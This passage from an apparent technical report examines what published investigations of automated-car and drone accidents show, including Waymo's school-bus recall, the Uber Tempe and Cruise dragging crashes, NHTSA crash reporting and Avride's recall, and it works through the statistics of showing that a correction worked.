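Choosing demonstrations to match the failures clearly helped, but the benefit of remembering earlier rounds is less certain. Each planner's figure comes from 180 trials, which would give the 13-point difference in stacking a margin of error of about 9 points. But those trials involved only three separately trained networks, so the real margin is probably wider. The researchers also acknowledge that they did not separately measure how much the dataset locks and other provenance records contributed. The final tests covered only the task that each network was learning, so they don't show whether the new data harmed performance on other tasks.

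### How many clean flights are enough?

After the tests, the company has to watch the corrected drones in service. If each flight has a probability p of being unsafe and the flights are independent, the chance of n clean flights in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The company can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any p for which this chance is below 5 percent. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

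because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. No unsafe flights in 100 therefore means only that the rate is probably below 3 percent.

The invented company had 20 unsafe flights in 10,000, or 0.2 percent. To show that the corrected drones have a lower rate, it needs about 1,500 flights (3 / 0.002), all of them safe. The whole fleet would fly that many in five days. It is wiser to correct a few drones first, but 5 percent of the fleet would need three months. If one flight is unsafe, the total needed rises to about 2,400. Showing that crashes alone occur in fewer than 1 flight in 10,000 takes 30,000 flights without a crash.

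The flights must also include the conditions that caused the accident, because flights on calm days don't test how the drone handles gusts. If only one flight in 50 passes close to a tree in a strong gust, 1,500 flights contain about 30 such passes. Thirty passes without a collision show only that the drone hits the tree in less than about 10 percent of them, which was already true in the replays once the images arrived on time.

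Replays can supply the rare conditions, but they measure the failure rate in the simulator, which may differ from the rate on the street. The count also starts again whenever the company installs new weights.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

Texas law requires drivers to stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus showing its stop signals. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a news report about a Waymo car that had not done so. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the car came out of a side street, drove across the front of a stopped bus near children getting off, and continued past the bus's extended stop arm.

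Waymo had meanwhile noticed that its cars were passing school buses more often. The company explains why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its driving software had long included a feature that moves the car along if the car seems to be blocking a bus or other priority vehicle. In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method of predicting other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drove on. Regression tests are meant to catch this kind of side effect, in which a change to one part of the software makes a previously harmless feature in another part hazardous.

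Waymo installed a correction in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December. The corrected software no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo reported no collisions and linked 12 citations to the fault. Its chief safety officer told KSAT that he believed the cars were now better than human drivers in this respect (*Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025).

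There were already signs of other causes. Waymo had said that in the incident that prompted the investigation, the car could not see the lights and stop sign from its angle, according to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*. New priorities would not solve that sensing problem. The school district in Austin, Texas, wrote in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025) that it had recorded 19 violations by 20 November. Five came after Waymo's letter of 5 November, which assured the district that software updates were in place. In one of them, a car drove past a bus while a child who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

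Some cars may still have been running the old software during those five violations, so the violations don't prove that the correction failed. An investigator needs each car's software version to find out, and NHTSA asked Waymo for it. It also requested video from at least 30 seconds before each violation to 30 seconds after it, matched to the path the car was planning and its predictions about other road users.

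An incident on 12 January 2026, almost two months after the last installation, is more informative. NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), says that an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus. Nobody was hurt.

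In the recalled fault, the car drove on because its software determined that the car was in the way. Here the car waited, then drove on after a remote assistant gave it the wrong answer. Software that passed every test for the recalled fault could still have failed in this way. NHTSA had identified this possibility in its letter of 3 December, which asked Waymo to describe the remote assistants' role and the criteria they used to let a car pass a bus.

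The assistant's mistake may not be the root cause. The NTSB's preliminary account doesn't explain why the car needed to ask, what the assistant could see or why one answer was enough. Retraining the assistants would address only the mistake. A guard could keep the car stationary whenever its cameras detect an extended stop arm, whatever the assistant answers, but it would not help if the cameras missed the arm. Waymo also worked with the school district to collect data on different light patterns, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, which suggests that Waymo saw room to improve how the cars recognise bus signals.

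Narrowing the operating conditions would have addressed all of these causes at once. In November the Austin district demanded that Waymo stop driving during the hours when school buses run. Waymo refused, according to the CBS News report *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. It argued that its cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week, have had no collisions in the incidents under investigation and are safer around buses than human drivers. It also praised the district for reducing violations by human drivers, which had exceeded 10,000 a year. A fair comparison would use violations per encounter, because human drivers meet far more buses. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, asks what criteria a company should use to decide when to suspend operations if its cars repeatedly break a traffic law, and points out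 that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the correction. NHTSA will assess whether the correction was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

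Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after the correction, but not necessarily more often, even though most of the incidents came after it. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, whereas a year passed between then and the query. If there had been 20 incidents in those nine weeks and 30 in the 40 school weeks that followed, most would have come after the correction even though the weekly rate had fallen by two-thirds. The real figures are not public, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based partly on NHTSA's filing.

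Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. If its cars meet 2,000 school buses a week, 25 school weeks without a violation would put the rate below about 1 in 17,000 encounters. But not every violation leads to a citation. The first known case of the recalled fault, in September 2025, did not lead to a citation, and Waymo found it through its own monitoring.

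It is therefore still unproven whether the November 2025 correction removed the fault it was meant to fix, and whether the later incidents share a cause. The NTSB has not yet published a probable cause for the January incident. To measure the correction's effect, NHTSA would need a record of every violation, the software version the car was running each time, and the number of school buses the cars encountered. It asked Waymo for all three in December 2025.

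## What published investigations of self-driving cars and drones show

Companies rarely publish enough about an accident for outsiders to check the findings. Two crashes in which automated cars hit pedestrians are exceptions, because the published reports include second-by-second timelines of what the software did.

### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if needed. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) draws on unusually good evidence. Uber supplied a log of what the system detected, how it labelled each object, where it expected the object to go and what it planned to do. Investigators also had video of the road and the operator,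 a log from the tablet she used to report problems, and 8 to 15 seconds of data from Volvo's own computers. The Volvo data matched Uber's data on the car's motion.

The log contains this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label for the pedestrian | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
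| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. A single position doesn't reveal movement, so the software usually predicted that the pedestrian would stay where she was. If the label then stayed the same for a moment, it predicted that she would travel along the lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. It did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

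The wrong labels were therefore only part of the problem. If the software had kept each object's past positions, even an "unknown object" moving steadily across the road would have looked dangerous. Uber later changed the software to keep those positions.

The system also delayed emergency braking for one second, to avoid braking hard for false alarms, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. After that, it would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gently. In Tempe the alarm came 0.2 seconds before the impact.

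Removing this rule alone would have made little difference, because Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could build up. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the software detected the danger. If it had started braking immediately, it would still have reached that point at about 35 mph instead of 39. With the limit Uber adopted after the crash, which is four times as high, it would have reached it at about 23 mph. These rough estimates use the logged speeds and ignore any brake delay.

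The operator told investigators that her attention had been on the tablet. The tablet's log recorded no interaction around the time of the crash, and a streaming service's records showed that a television programme was playing on her phone throughout the trip. Video showed her looking down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, including most of the last six seconds. In a test under the same lighting, a police officer in the car could see a pedestrian from 637 feet (194 metres) away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

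Uber had made such inattention more likely. In autumn 2017 it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. It filmed its operators but rarely reviewed the video, and it had no safety division. Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight of operators, the pedestrian's decision to cross there, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. The software's failure to predict her path appears only in the detailed findings, as a limitation whose risk Uber had not managed. An engineer who read only the probable cause might hire more attentive operators and leave the software alone. The discarded positions probably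 also qualify as a root cause, defined as a necessary and correctable factor.

Two simulations tested other corrections. Uber reran the crash with software from September 2018, which began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision. Volvo simulated its braking system with 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Both results are plausible, but each company was testing its own product. Volvo also assumed perfect sensors, and the specification for its system covered pedestrians only at car speeds up to 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed for most of the approach.

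A simpler recorder would have given a much less clear picture of the crash. The first UN rule for automated-driving recorders requires little more than a list of events, timed to the nearest second. That list would have shown the operator overriding the system by steering at about the moment of impact. A reader could easily have concluded that she was driving when the car hit the pedestrian, although she took the wheel only 0.02 seconds before impact.

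A better recorder would mainly have helped to explain why the system kept switching between labels. The NTSB says the system never recognised a pedestrian because its design did not consider people crossing away from a crosswalk, but that doesn't explain the switching between other labels. With the software's exact inputs and its score for each possible label, investigators could have rerun those moments and looked for what made the label change.

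### San Francisco, 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then drove another 20 feet (6 metres) with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise (2024) released a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on how the company had dealt with regulators. Its appendix is a partly redacted technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined their separate timelines:

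| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 to −5.3 | The pedestrian crosses the taxi's lane against a red signal while the taxi accelerates from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane because of oncoming traffic |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane, when the taxi is 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) from the point of impact |
| −0.25 | The taxi starts to brake and steer away, at 19.1 mph |
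| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and its software registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between its wheel speeds triggers a stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest |

Exponent identified the root cause of the second movement as the software mistaking the collision for a side impact. The software was designed to pull over into the outermost lane after a side impact. If it had classified the collision correctly, it would have made an emergency stop and stayed there. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but the edge of that lane was wrong on its map, so the software kept looking for a better place to stop.

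Exponent calls the map error a contributing factor, but its account implies that a correct map would also have kept the taxi in place. Both errors therefore count equally as causes under the counterfactual test, and engineers should correct both.

The software misjudged the impact because it was no longer tracking the pedestrian's position. The taxi's body blocked much of the area near the bumper from its lidar, which measures distance with laser light. But a wide-angle camera showed her legs from the impact until the taxi's final stop. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. Because the camera supplied the information, the failure counts as one of perception rather than sensing.

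Exponent's figures suggest that the taxi could have avoided hitting the woman. Exponent calculated that braking at least 0.78 seconds before the impact would have prevented contact. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the taxi did, which left the software 2.1 seconds to react. Yet Exponent concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her, and Cruise wrote that the taxi "unavoidably struck her".

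Exponent also argued that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her, because people take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. That may be true, but a computer should be faster. Koopman objects that Exponent switches between human and machine standards, using whichever favors the taxi. He adds that the taxi should not have been accelerating while she was in its lane, even though the software correctly predicted that she would leave in time. California law requires drivers to slow down or take other care when approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

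The taxi restarted a twentieth of a second after it stopped. Cruise's remote assistants connected within five seconds of the impact, but the taxi was already pulling over. Koopman recommends a short wait for remote assistance after any collision. That wait would probably have prevented the dragging, even with the wrong impact type and the wrong map, as long as the assistants looked at the video before letting the taxi move.

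### What Cruise showed the regulators

The taxi had recorded the dragging, but the evidence reached people slowly. Within minutes of the crash, Cruise had a 14-second video that ended before the dragging began. A 45-second video from nine cameras showed the dragging and became available at 2:14 a.m. An engineer learned of the dragging from the remote assistance data and told colleagues at 3:45 a.m. Nobody received a notification about the longer video until 6:28 a.m., when the rest of the taxi's data had finished uploading.

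More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met regulators later that day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, says Cruise did not disclose the dragging at their meeting and that the DMV learned of it from another agency. Cruise employees say they played the full video, or tried to, but had trouble with the internet connection. They admit they didn't mention the dragging aloud. They expected officials to see it and ask questions.

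Cruise's disclosures varied by agency. San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments saw the full video and discussed the dragging with Cruise. NHTSA received a copy of the video within hours, but Cruise's first two written reports to it did not mention the dragging. Fortune (2024), citing documents seen by Bloomberg News, reports that Cruise told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the pedestrian.

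Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had played or attempted to play the full video, and that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead. The firm interviewed 88 people, none of them regulators, and reviewed more than 205,000 documents. A forensic review could not determine which video the DMV had seen. The firm's clients were Cruise and General Motors, and Smith (2024) points out that the report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

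It is therefore still uncertain what appeared on the DMV's screen, but no one disputes that Cruise failed to tell the DMV about the most serious part of the accident. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and in November Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they behave after a collision. A year later, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation.

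For this crash, a simple event log might have helped more than extra sensor data. A list with the entries "collision detected", "vehicle stopped" and "vehicle moved" would have shown police and Cruise's managers on the first night that something had happened after the impact. The proposed UN requirement for images from 7 seconds before a collision to 7 seconds after would also produce a 14-second video, but that video would include about five of the seven seconds of the second movement.

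To settle the dispute about the meetings, Cruise would have needed a record of which file it played to whom, which a vehicle recorder could not have provided. Similarly, Cruise's database could show who had opened the incident's page but not who had viewed the photographs taken at the scene.

### A child hit in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car without passengers hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she had got out of a car in a queue and run into the road past a stopped Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph when it braked. It hit her with its front right and stopped almost immediately. She reported minor injuries. A remote assistant called the emergency services. Cruise apparently never did so in San Francisco.

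Waymo says the car slowed to under 6 mph before the impact, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. The NTSB did not confirm or dispute that speed in its preliminary account, and it has not yet named a cause. It has video from the car and from a school security camera, so it can check Waymo's figure against footage the company doesn't control.

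Waymo also claims that a human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at 14 mph, according to The Washington Times (2026). If both drivers brake equally hard from 17 mph, the software would have to start braking about a quarter of a second before the human to hit her at 6 mph instead of 14. To check the claim, investigators would need to know when the girl first became visible, when the software detected her and when it commanded the brakes. They would also need the reaction time Waymo assumed for the human.

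The comparison seems to be based on a fixed speed of 17 mph. During hard braking, the square of a car's speed falls by about the same amount over each metre. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph reduces the square by 253 (17² − 6²), while stopping from 15 mph reduces it by only 225 (15²). By Waymo's rounded figures, a car travelling at 15 mph that began braking at the same point would therefore have stopped just short of her.

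The speed limit at the scene was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. Waymo may well be right that its car reacted faster than a person would have, but for prevention it is more useful to ask whether the car should have been going more slowly past a queue of cars outside a school.

### The Standing General Order

Many automated-car crashes in the United States become public through NHTSA's Standing General Order, which the agency issued in June 2021 and revised in 2025. The order requires named companies to report certain crashes on public roads if the automated system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. It covers driverless cars and driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a person supervises.

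A company has five days to report a serious crash, such as one that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or involves a pedestrian or cyclist. NHTSA received Waymo's formal report on the Santa Monica crash five days after it happened. For automated driving systems, companies also report less serious crashes that cause more than $1,000 in property damage, but only monthly.

Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold three items as confidential business information: the software version, whether the car was within its approved operating conditions, and the description of what happened. An investigator would want all three. Without the software version, for example, outsiders can't tell whether a crash happened before or after the software was corrected. NHTSA also removes details that could identify people. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a copy of one report from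 Dallas, has the day and street names blanked out.

The same report shows why a count of crashes can't establish their causes. The company says its car entered a junction on a green light and collided with a pickup truck that had run a red one. The crash counts towards the total for Avride, which developed the car's driving system, even if the car wasn't at fault.

The 30-second rule has a similar effect. At 60 mph a car covers about 800 metres in that time, so a driver can switch off or override the system well before the impact and the crash still counts. The rule is sensible because it stops companies from excluding crashes in which the system disengaged at the last moment. But it also means that a system counted as "in use" may not have been controlling the car when it crashed. In 2026 the NTSB confirmed that the driver in a fatal Tesla crash had overridden the system. Investigators needed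 the vehicle's data to establish this, because crash totals don't include that detail.

Some of Tesla's robotaxi crashes happened while a remote operator was driving. The cause of such a crash could be the operator's mistake, a delay in the video link or the situation in which the software handed over control. An investigator would need the images as the operator saw them, the time each one arrived and the exact time the operator took over.

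Crash totals also don't account for how far the cars drove. A company with 20 crashes in 10 million miles has a lower rate than one with 5 crashes in a million miles, and the rates are still hard to compare if one company drives mostly at night. NHTSA's own staff present the data in Espeland (2026), *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, and state that they are making no safety claims.

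The order requires companies to report what they know, but not to make their cars record more data. After investigating two crashes involving Ford's partial automation, the NTSB (2026) listed the lack of federal data-recording requirements as a safety issue. In *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, NHTSA seeks approval to continue the reporting programme, with modifications, for three more years.

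### Sixteen Avride crashes

The reports are more useful for deciding what to investigate. In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride after 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin (*ODI Resume*, 2026). An operator was in the driver's seat in every crash, and one crash allegedly caused a minor injury. NHTSA staff watched video of every crash and grouped the crashes by what the car did. Some cars changed lanes into other vehicles. Others failed to slow for vehicles ahead or hit stationary objects that partly blocked the lane.

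The document lists 18 report numbers for the 16 crashes. Three of the numbers differ only in their last digit, so they are probably successive versions of one report. Counting reports instead of crashes would overstate the total by an eighth.

Avride recalled the software in 223 vehicles in August. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), which contains the company's account, says 21 incidents prompted the investigation, without explaining the difference. It attributes the defect to "scenario-dependent constraints" under which the software could make inaccurate sideways movements "with high confidence", but doesn't say whether the software failed to detect the other vehicle, mispredicted its path, or predicted it correctly and merged anyway.

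Avride says it resolved the problem with three updates released between 5 January and 26 March 2026. The last update had reached every car by 27 April, nine days before NHTSA opened its investigation. The incidents took place between December and April, so some may have involved cars that already had one or more of the updates. As in Waymo's school-bus recall, outsiders can't judge the correction without knowing which software version each car was running at the time. Avride also examined its own records of near misses and operator takeovers, which would be better evidence than 16 crashes, but the recall report doesn't include them.

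The recall also covers only sideways movements. It does not mention cars that failed to slow for a vehicle ahead or drove into a stationary object, although NHTSA had identified both behaviours. These may have a different cause. The omission is easy to notice because NHTSA grouped the crashes by behaviour.

### Drones

Official drone reports so far concern conventional rather than learned controllers. In June 2016, Facebook's solar-powered drone Aquila broke part of its right wing while landing after its first full-scale flight in Arizona. The NTSB found that a gust had pushed it beyond its speed limit. The autopilot had lowered the nose to return to the planned descent path, which increased its speed further.

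Engineers had written the autopilot's rules, so they could see that it lowered the nose because the aircraft was too high. If a neural network had given the same command, investigators would have needed its recorded inputs and its weights to find out why.

Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) investigated a July 2019 accident at Goodwood. The remote pilot of a 95 kg Alauda Airspeeder lost control during a demonstration, and the emergency cut-off switch did not work. The drone climbed to about 8,000 feet and entered airspace used by airliners. When its battery ran down, it fell into a field about 40 metres from occupied houses, without injuring anyone.

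The AAIB criticised the drone's design and workmanship and found untrue statements in the safety case the operator had submitted to the aviation regulator. A better onboard recorder could have preserved the state of the radio link and the moment the cut-off command arrived, but it would not have exposed the untrue statements. Investigators could find those only by comparing the documents with the aircraft.

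As of October 2026, no official investigation report appears to have attributed a drone accident to a neural-network controller. This is weak evidence that such controllers are safe, because few commercial drones use them for flight control and authorities rarely investigate accidents in which a small drone hurts nobody. Investigators could also miss a network's role if the drone's recorder stored only the conventional autopilot's data.
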